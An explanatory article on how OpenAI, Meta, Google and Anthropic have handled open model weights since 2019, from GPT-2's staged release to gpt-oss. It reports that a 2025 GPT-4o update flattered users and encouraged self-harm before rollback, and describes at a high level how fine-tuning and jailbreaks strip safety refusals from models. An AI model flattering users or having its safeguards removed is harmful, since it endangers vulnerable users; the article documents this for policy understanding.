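# What OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic have said about open model weights since 2019

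## What does it mean to release a model's weights?

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic are American companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After training a model, each company decides how outsiders may use it. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download a copy. The four companies have chosen differently since 2019, and OpenAI and Meta have each changed course. The companies and their critics have explained these choices by citing safety, business and competition with China.

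A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous number of examples. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a report on open models that the weights determine how a model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output.

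Training is the expensive part of producing a model. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 has 116.8 billion weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The finished weights are a file of about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who downloads the file can use the model without repeating the training.

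Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), to use a model that runs on someone else's computers, usually for a fee. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the API price was $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produced, according to Wu (2026) in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner, while an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download.

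### What a download allows

A person who has the weights can run the model without telling anyone. This matters to hospitals and banks, which can use the model on confidential records without sending them to its developer. Hardware needs vary widely. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. People without such machines can rent access to the model from a hosting company, and Meta listed seven at launch. An open-weight model can therefore also have an API, which a company other than its developer can run.

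The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on new examples so that it behaves differently. A firm might train it on text in a language that the original training neglected. Fine-tuning usually takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, but they keep control of the service and can refuse a job. Researchers who study the inner workings of models also often need the weights, which an API does not expose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts such research among the main benefits of open release.

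The same freedom makes safeguards easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can weaken or remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

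Users can also get round the safeguards on closed models, with carefully worded prompts ("jailbreaks") and sometimes by fine-tuning through an API, but the safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to defeat. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and they expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the danger from the most capable models of the day. This is only partly reassuring, because one such group can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else.

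Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them indefinitely. The French developer Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so nobody can now recall those copies. But a copy gives its owner no right to later versions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on AI search tools, warns that an organisation that builds on another developer's weights may be unable to move to newer ones. It can keep using and fine-tuning the weights it has, but the developer may close later models or attach stricter terms to them.

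### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer charge everyone who uses the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website in July 2026 that users of open-weight models pay only for the computing power to run them. The developer can still sell a hosted version, but often in competition with other firms that have the same weights. It may also profit indirectly if the free model helps sell its other products.

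A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor its users. Over an API, it can check who its customers are, watch for signs of abuse and close accounts. Tse and colleagues concede that even an API provider sees only part of what people end up doing with a model. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer sees nothing unless they choose to report back.

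The power to correct a mistake is probably the most serious loss. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it cannot make anyone switch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model library Hugging Face, and which OpenAI could not recall. OpenAI had acknowledged in its model card that attackers could retrain the model and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

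A company that keeps its weights closed can withdraw a model from all its users, as Anthropic unwillingly did in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. They were offline that night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable was back by 1 July. No order could have had that effect on weights that people had already downloaded. A government worried about misuse will see this as a point in favour of closed models, though a business that had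 built its product on Fable might well see it as a reason to prefer open ones.

A company can therefore release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot undo the release. When people say that a company has "closed" its models, they can only mean the new ones. Because release is permanent, a company with doubts has a reason to wait, whether it is worried about biological weapons or revenue. This is one reason it is hard to infer a company's motives from its releases.

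A competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Anthropic sells the kind of model that distillers copy, so it has a commercial interest in preventing distillation as well as a stated concern for security.

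### Open weights, open source and licences

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but programmers use the phrase more strictly. Open-source software comes with its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) and the right to change and share that code. Weights are a poor equivalent of source code because nobody can tell from them how the developer made the model.

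The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply what a person would need in order to exercise those freedoms:

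- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer may withhold data it cannot share but must still describe that data completely. The Initiative applies the same test to the phrase "open source weights", so publishing the weights alone does not meet it.

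Others, including researchers, use "open-source" more loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that people generally use the term both for models released with all their components and for models whose developers publish the weights but withhold other parts. An organisation that has only the weights can fine-tune a model, but it cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data or test a different design.

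A company that releases a model's weights also chooses a licence, which sets the legal terms of use. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, allows almost any use, including commercial use. A restricted licence lets people download the weights but limits who may use them or for what. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence with "limited commercial terms", which allow "many developers", and so presumably not all, to use the model for free. A permissive licence alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense, which also requires detailed information about the training data. OpenAI described the training data for gpt-oss only in outline.

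The NTIA noted that restrictions of this kind can be hard to enforce. Criminals will ignore them, though a large company with a legal department will probably comply. A restricted licence is therefore a better defence against commercial rivals than against misuse, even when a company presents its terms as a safety measure.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options on a scale that other writers on the subject have adopted. The version below follows that scale, with gated downloads and the two types of licence as separate steps.

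| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, in Solaiman's survey |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its launch |
| Gated download | Weights, for approved researchers | Meta's first LLaMA model |
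| Open weights, restricted licence | Weights, with limits on use | Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights, for almost any use | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Solaiman also counts staged release as a separate level, though it is perhaps better seen as a schedule for moving along the scale and looking for trouble at each step. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months.

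Gated download is the least stable option. The developer approves each applicant, but an approved applicant can send the file to anyone, and the developer cannot fully monitor this. Meta's first LLaMA leaked within weeks of its announcement in 2023. Stability AI had planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered a hosted version. Gating still hinders casual misuse, but a company that relies on it should expect that the weights may become public.

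### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders have to infer what a company thinks about open weights from four kinds of evidence. The first is its public statements, such as blog posts, interviews and testimony. The second is its written policies, above all its safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The third is its release record, which shows which weights it published, when, and under what licence. The fourth is a few private documents, mostly emails and internal papers that became public through lawsuits or leaks.

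A company's position on open-weight policy often differs from its own release decisions. In the summer of 2026, Meta, Google and OpenAI joined dozens of other companies in signing a letter that urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Some weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, as a closed model. Anthropic did not sign the letter, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, but Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. None of this is necessarily hypocritical, because the letter concerned what the law should permit, and a company can want the freedom to publish weights without wanting to publish its own best ones.

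A company's written policies also don't determine which models it releases. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in Meta's safety framework. But meeting such thresholds only permits a release, and a company may still keep a model closed for commercial reasons. It may also rewrite its framework without changing what it releases.

The release record is the hardest evidence to dispute, since the files are either available or not, but it doesn't include the company's reasons. Private documents sometimes do, and they can show what executives told one another when they were not addressing customers or legislators. But an email may record only one person's opinion at one moment, and the parties to a lawsuit choose which emails to put forward. A change in any one of these four records is therefore weak evidence of a change in the others, and a claim that a company "changed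 its mind" needs support from more than one of them.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, published it that November, kept its later language models closed, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. It kept its best model closed for part of 2026, then in October published the weights of a model that PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. Google has released small open-weight models under the name Gemma since 2024 while keeping Gemini, its strongest line, closed. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model.

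## Why did OpenAI stop releasing its language models?

When OpenAI first withheld a language model, in 2019, it cited only the danger of misuse. It also cited revenue in 2020, and in 2023 its chief scientist said that competition was the main reason for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. Emails and text messages that came out later show that its leaders had been weighing money and competition for years. In 2022 they also considered publishing a model to hold back rivals.

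OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who provided much of its early money. OpenAI published most of its research at first, but in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, it warned that "safety and security concerns" would probably lead it to publish less. The Charter gives no commercial reason for this.

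### GPT-2

The first case came ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue for a page or more, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

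OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper and a version of the model about 8% of the full size. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote the announcement with six others. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They accepted that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

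In May OpenAI settled on a staged release. It published a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August, and let selected research groups study the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the gaps between stages left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

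Meanwhile, others were building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced on Twitter that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

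OpenAI published the full model in November, along with what it and its partners had found. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on, having estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9%. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

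That last finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it had no way to monitor what people did with copies on their own computers. Most people had also only had the smaller versions until November. Still, the company had named a danger, looked for it, found little and published the weights. That same year, it created a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. If OpenAI had been holding GPT-2 back to sell it, it would probably not have given it away. Safety explains the decision to withhold GPT-2 better than it explains OpenAI's other decisions to withhold language models.

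### GPT-3 and the API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened its API, which ran models from the GPT-3 family, but did not release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that published weights would mostly benefit larger companies, whereas an API could serve small ones too. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, but could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

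The first reason is easy to believe. In a post about its relationship with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for computing. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights, other companies could have used them to undercut its prices.

The argument from running costs is much weaker. It is a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have offered one and also published the weights. Other companies could then have rented GPT-3 to small businesses, as hosting companies now do with open-weight models. OpenAI seems to have dropped the argument since. When OpenAI (2024) described the decision again in a comment to the US government, it repeated the other two reasons but not this one.

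OpenAI did act on the third reason, its concern about misuse. It admitted only approved customers and reviewed every application before launch, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam or deception. OpenAI could not have done any of this if it had published the weights. The concern also fits OpenAI's statement, when it released the full GPT-2, that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent. GPT-3's output was much more reliable and coherent than GPT-2's.

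But the same controls also meant that paying customers had to use OpenAI's own service. The announcement doesn't show whether the company would have published GPT-3 without a product to sell. OpenAI had also changed what it meant by gradual release. It published GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full weights, but for GPT-3 it said it would broaden access over time by letting more people use the API.

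### GPT-4 and Sutskever's change of mind

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it began to withhold much more than weights. It had disclosed GPT-3's size (175 billion weights) and broadly described its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

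Publishing the weights would have ended this secrecy, since anyone who has a model's weights can see its size and architecture. OpenAI's reasons for hiding these details were therefore also reasons to withhold the weights.

According to Kahn (2023) in Fortune, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily due to "a competitive environment", in which OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason in future, once models could easily do serious harm. The technical report lists both reasons without ranking them, so someone who read only the report would probably have given safety more weight than Sutskever did.

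Around the same time, he said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*). He argued that AI would at some point become so powerful that open-sourcing it would be unwise. His argument was about future systems and does not imply that publishing GPT-2 had done any harm. By contrast, Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source (Fortune, 2025).

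OpenAI still released the weights of some models in these years, including CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which turns speech into text. Neither could replace GPT-3 or GPT-4 in a customer's product, and neither was much use for writing propaganda or spam. Because a company could have released them whether it was worried about misuse or protecting its sales, the releases do little to show which concern mattered more to OpenAI.

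### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

Most of the private record comes from a lawsuit that Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, filed against the company in February 2024. He claimed that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. Both sides had reason to choose documents that suited them. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the jurors were deciding Musk's legal claims, not whether OpenAI should have published its models.

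OpenAI published the most important early email in March 2024 to show that Musk had known its plans. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded a complaint from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory. Hassabis objected to the founders' praise of open-source AI, called the approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to a blog post. Sutskever summarised the post's argument in his reply. It held that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that had published everything would have made it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one.

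Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as the technology advanced. He wrote that the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever set out this plan years before OpenAI had a product, in response to an argument about safety. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI thought of safety only when it had something to sell.

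Sutskever had added, however, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its 2024 post, it stopped just before that clause. The clause suggests that openness was partly a way for a new laboratory to attract researchers, and OpenAI would have needed that less as it became famous. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quotes the clause and concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic, but one clause is not enough to show that, since Sutskever may have seen other benefits that he did not mention.

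OpenAI's leaders heard the competitive case against openness in early 2018. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not seriously compete with Google. He thought that if OpenAI kept publishing its research, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the note to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and told them Karpathy was right. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exchange. OpenAI did not publicly cite competition as a reason for secrecy until 2023.

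Microsoft's money gave OpenAI another reason to keep its models closed. In September 2020 the technology press reported that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk publicly complained that this was "the opposite of open". Altman defended the deal in a text message to Musk, writing that OpenAI could not match DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get the money with the least compromise. Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but OpenAI remained free to release its own work.

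His example of such a release was the API. An exclusive licence would presumably be worth much less to Microsoft if anyone could download the model, but OpenAI did not mention this in its three public reasons. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft quietly invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and gained the right to sell any model that OpenAI developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work).

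### The plan to release a model in 2022

By 2022 Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, was competing with OpenAI and giving its models away. On 1 October that year Altman emailed OpenAI's board about the company's open-source strategy. The email became public through the lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison posted a passage from it in July 2026. In that passage, Altman proposed building a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and releasing it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (Willison, 2026). He thought that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

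A free model could have this effect because a new laboratory's first model is usually modest. If it is about as good as one that anyone can download, few customers will pay for it and investors have less reason to fund a second. OpenAI would lose some API sales, but it had much better models to sell. GPT-3 was more than two years old, and Altman had shown GPT-4 to Bill Gates and Microsoft's senior staff that August, according to a draft book by Microsoft's chief executive in the court papers.

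The proposal seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 2020 justification for the API, which was partly the danger of releasing a model like GPT-3 and being unable to take it back. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that two years of watching API customers had reassured it about models of that strength, and that holding back would protect nobody if Stability was about to publish a similar one. But Altman made neither argument in the quoted passage. The only benefits he named were that rivals would release less and that new ones would struggle to raise money. He also mentioned "extensive discussions" of open source, which may have covered safety.

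His colleagues did not all agree. In text messages from 2022 that Heath quotes, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not "going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, who led the company's technical work, wanted to reach the growing number of developers, and she too hoped to preserve OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to responding to Stability's upcoming release by rushing out a similar model within a couple of weeks "at any cost". Sutskever's messages seem to conflict with the regret about openness he expressed publicly the following spring, unless he meant that only much more powerful models should stay closed.

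OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. The success of ChatGPT, a closed product released in November 2022, may have made Altman's plan seem less urgent.

### Which reasons lasted

For each concern, the table lists the earliest sign of it in the private documents described here and the first time OpenAI publicly used it to justify withholding something.

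| Concern | In private | In public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and misuse | November 2015 | April 2018 | Repeated for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Revenue | May 2016 | June 2020 | Repeated in 2024 |
| Cost of running large models | None | June 2020 | Dropped by 2024 |
| Competition | January 2018 | March 2023 | The main reason for secrecy about GPT-4, according to Sutskever |

The two earliest entries come from the exhibits that The Verge lists. Before OpenAI had a name, Altman planned for its bylaws to require board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that it was fine to make money from proprietary AI, and that OpenAI might one day earn revenue itself. This second entry shows only that the founders had no objection in principle to a closed product, since Brockman was not arguing for secrecy at the time.

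Safety is the only reason OpenAI gave throughout, but what it meant by safety varied. In 2016 and 2023, Sutskever was worried about AI far more powerful than any that existed. In 2019 and 2020, the company was mainly worried about spam, propaganda and harassment. OpenAI could look for these dangers, and when it found little sign of them with GPT-2, it published the model.

Revenue and competition mattered more as OpenAI's business grew. Microsoft's investment rose from $1 billion in 2019 to more than $13 billion by 2024, and Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure the largest part of it. The worry about GPT-2 faded after a few months of monitoring, but these pressures last longer because a company that publishes the weights of its best model loses sales for as long as customers would have paid for it. They weaken once the model is worth little to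 its owner, as was roughly true of GPT-3 when Altman proposed giving away its equivalent.

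## Why did OpenAI release gpt-oss in 2025?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models and its first since GPT-2 in 2019. By then Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were all releasing capable open-weight models. OpenAI said it wanted to widen access to AI, to serve customers who had to run models on their own computers, and to have the world build on American AI. The evidence for customer demand is the most concrete, because OpenAI said that most of its API customers were also using other companies' open models.

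### From a Reddit answer to a launch

In late January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's free R1 model had shaken the industry, Altman took questions from the public on Reddit. Asked about releasing model weights, he replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Press reports tended to quote only the phrase about history. Willison posted the whole answer, in which Altman added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that the matter was "not our current highest priority". OpenAI had not yet committed to anything.

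Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities, one that would work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's technical lead was shrinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* quotes Altman's recent admission that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". The company was not acting out of financial desperation, as it had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

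Altman also used the announcement to mock Meta, whose Llama licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users. He wrote that OpenAI would not do "anything silly like" that. The company planned to consult developers at events in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said the company would test what happened when hostile outsiders fine-tuned the model, and would not release anything that might pose a catastrophic risk. According to ASCII.jp (2025), Altman repeated the promise of an open model at the TED conference and in testimony to the US Senate, which would have made it embarrassing to drop.

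OpenAI had aimed for early summer but postponed the launch twice. On 10 June Altman said the model would come later in the summer because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). He didn't explain what this was, and OpenAI didn't explain it in the launch announcement either.

On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again, explaining more specifically that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, made the same point, writing that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

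Outsiders cannot check either explanation. The July explanation is at least consistent with OpenAI's earlier conduct, since the company had been citing the danger of irreversible release since 2020. At launch, OpenAI also published the results of tests in which its staff had deliberately fine-tuned the larger model to be dangerous, and it may have spent part of the delay finishing those tests. The models came out about three weeks after the date Altman had abandoned.

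### The two models

Both models use a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks four of them to process each token. The larger model therefore uses only about 4% of its weights for each token, which makes it fast and cheap to run for its size. It still needs all its weights in memory, because the router may pick different experts for the next token. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

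| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Weights active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Comparable paid model, according to OpenAI | o4-mini | o3-mini |

OpenAI published the weights in a compressed format, using about four bits for most of them, so that the larger model would fit on one chip. At the usual sixteen bits, its 117 billion weights would need about 234 gigabytes. The models can handle 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel. They work only with text, mostly English, and their training data focused on science, programming and general knowledge.

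OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini, one of its smaller paid reasoning models, at general problem-solving and using software tools, and beat it on competition mathematics and health questions. It was slightly worse at programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss* gives gpt-oss-120b's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, as 2622, against 2719 for o4-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, the two open models scored 60% and 62%, while o4-mini scored 69% and the larger o3 scored 68%. The open models also made more factual errors, which OpenAI attributed to their size.

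OpenAI gave away a model similar to one it was charging for, though not to its best one. On 7 August, two days after launching gpt-oss, it released GPT-5 as a closed model, which left gpt-oss further behind its paid models.

The Apache 2.0 licence was less restrictive than Meta's. According to VentureBeat, a permissive licence was the most common request from the developers OpenAI had consulted. OpenAI also published a separate usage policy for the models.

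### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI published the weights, sample code for running the models, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It did not publish the training data or a full account of its methods, and it kept its stronger models closed. Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was not giving away its "crown jewels".

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had argued before the launch that OpenAI deliberately built the models only from publicly known components, so that it could release something useful without revealing how its paid models worked. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, agreed but was more forgiving. He told Goldman that Meta and Mistral also left out proprietary information, and that a company trying to help the public without endangering its main business was doing "by definition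 the best they can do".

OpenAI said that it had trained gpt-oss with its "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques" and had used a process similar to the one for o4-mini. Altman called the models "the result of billions of dollars of research". These statements and Patel's could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Patel was describing the architecture, which is visible in the published weights, while OpenAI was describing the training, which is not. The release therefore let users benefit from OpenAI's training techniques without showing competitors how to reproduce them.

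Goldman's article goes too far in counting the routing mechanism among the things OpenAI failed to describe. Nobody could run gpt-oss without a working router, so OpenAI's sample code had to include one. The article also gives the wrong number of experts (64, with 12 active). OpenAI did keep the router in its closed models secret, and that router may well be different.

Releasing a model without its training data was normal for the industry. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Before the launch, Forrester Research analyst Rowan Curran had expected OpenAI's model to be "much more opaque" than other open ones, but on training data it was about as opaque as the rest.

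Critics are right that OpenAI protected itself against rivals by withholding the training recipe, from which another laboratory would have learned much more than from the models alone. But the models are still useful to others. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records on its own computers, for example, needs a good model and has little use for the recipe. VentureBeat predicted that gpt-oss would "almost certainly" take some business from OpenAI's paid models.

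### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's broadest reason was to widen access to AI. Altman said he wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible", and OpenAI argued that free models would help poorer countries and small organisations that could not afford proprietary ones. It also planned to offer gpt-oss to charities through its non-profit. Its 2020 objection, that GPT-3 was too expensive for small companies to run, hardly applies to a model that fits on a laptop. But OpenAI could have made a small model for this purpose in any of the previous five years, so this reason doesn't explain why it released one in 2025.

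Customer demand explains the timing better. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in the spring that conversations with start-ups and developers had shown a need for models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use with full control of their data (Willison 2025). In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman 2025), Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks gave two examples of companies with such needs: a financial company that won't let customer data leave its own systems, and a manufacturer that wants AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell its API to either. By August it was testing gpt-oss with the telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and AI Sweden, a national research centre.

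Businesses with these needs could already use open models from other companies. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI staff said that most of the company's API customers combined such models with its paid ones. VentureBeat asked what share of customers did so and which models they used, but OpenAI declined to answer.

If the claim is right, a free model would have cost OpenAI less than it seems. Customers who used Llama or DeepSeek for some of their work were already paying OpenAI nothing for that work. If they switched to gpt-oss, they would still pay nothing, but their model would be designed to work with OpenAI's other tools, and they might find it easier to buy from OpenAI when they needed something stronger. Curran made the related argument that OpenAI could now build a complete system for a client, including the parts that had to run on the client's own machines. Greg Brockman,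 by then the company's president, called the open models "complementary" to its other products.

This also explains why gpt-oss was good but not too good. Rao had predicted in April that OpenAI would choose a model that was "big—but not too big", because it could not risk competing with its own paid products. In 2022, Altman's plan had been to discourage rivals by publishing a model first. By 2025 the rivals had published theirs, and OpenAI was instead trying to win back customers who used them.

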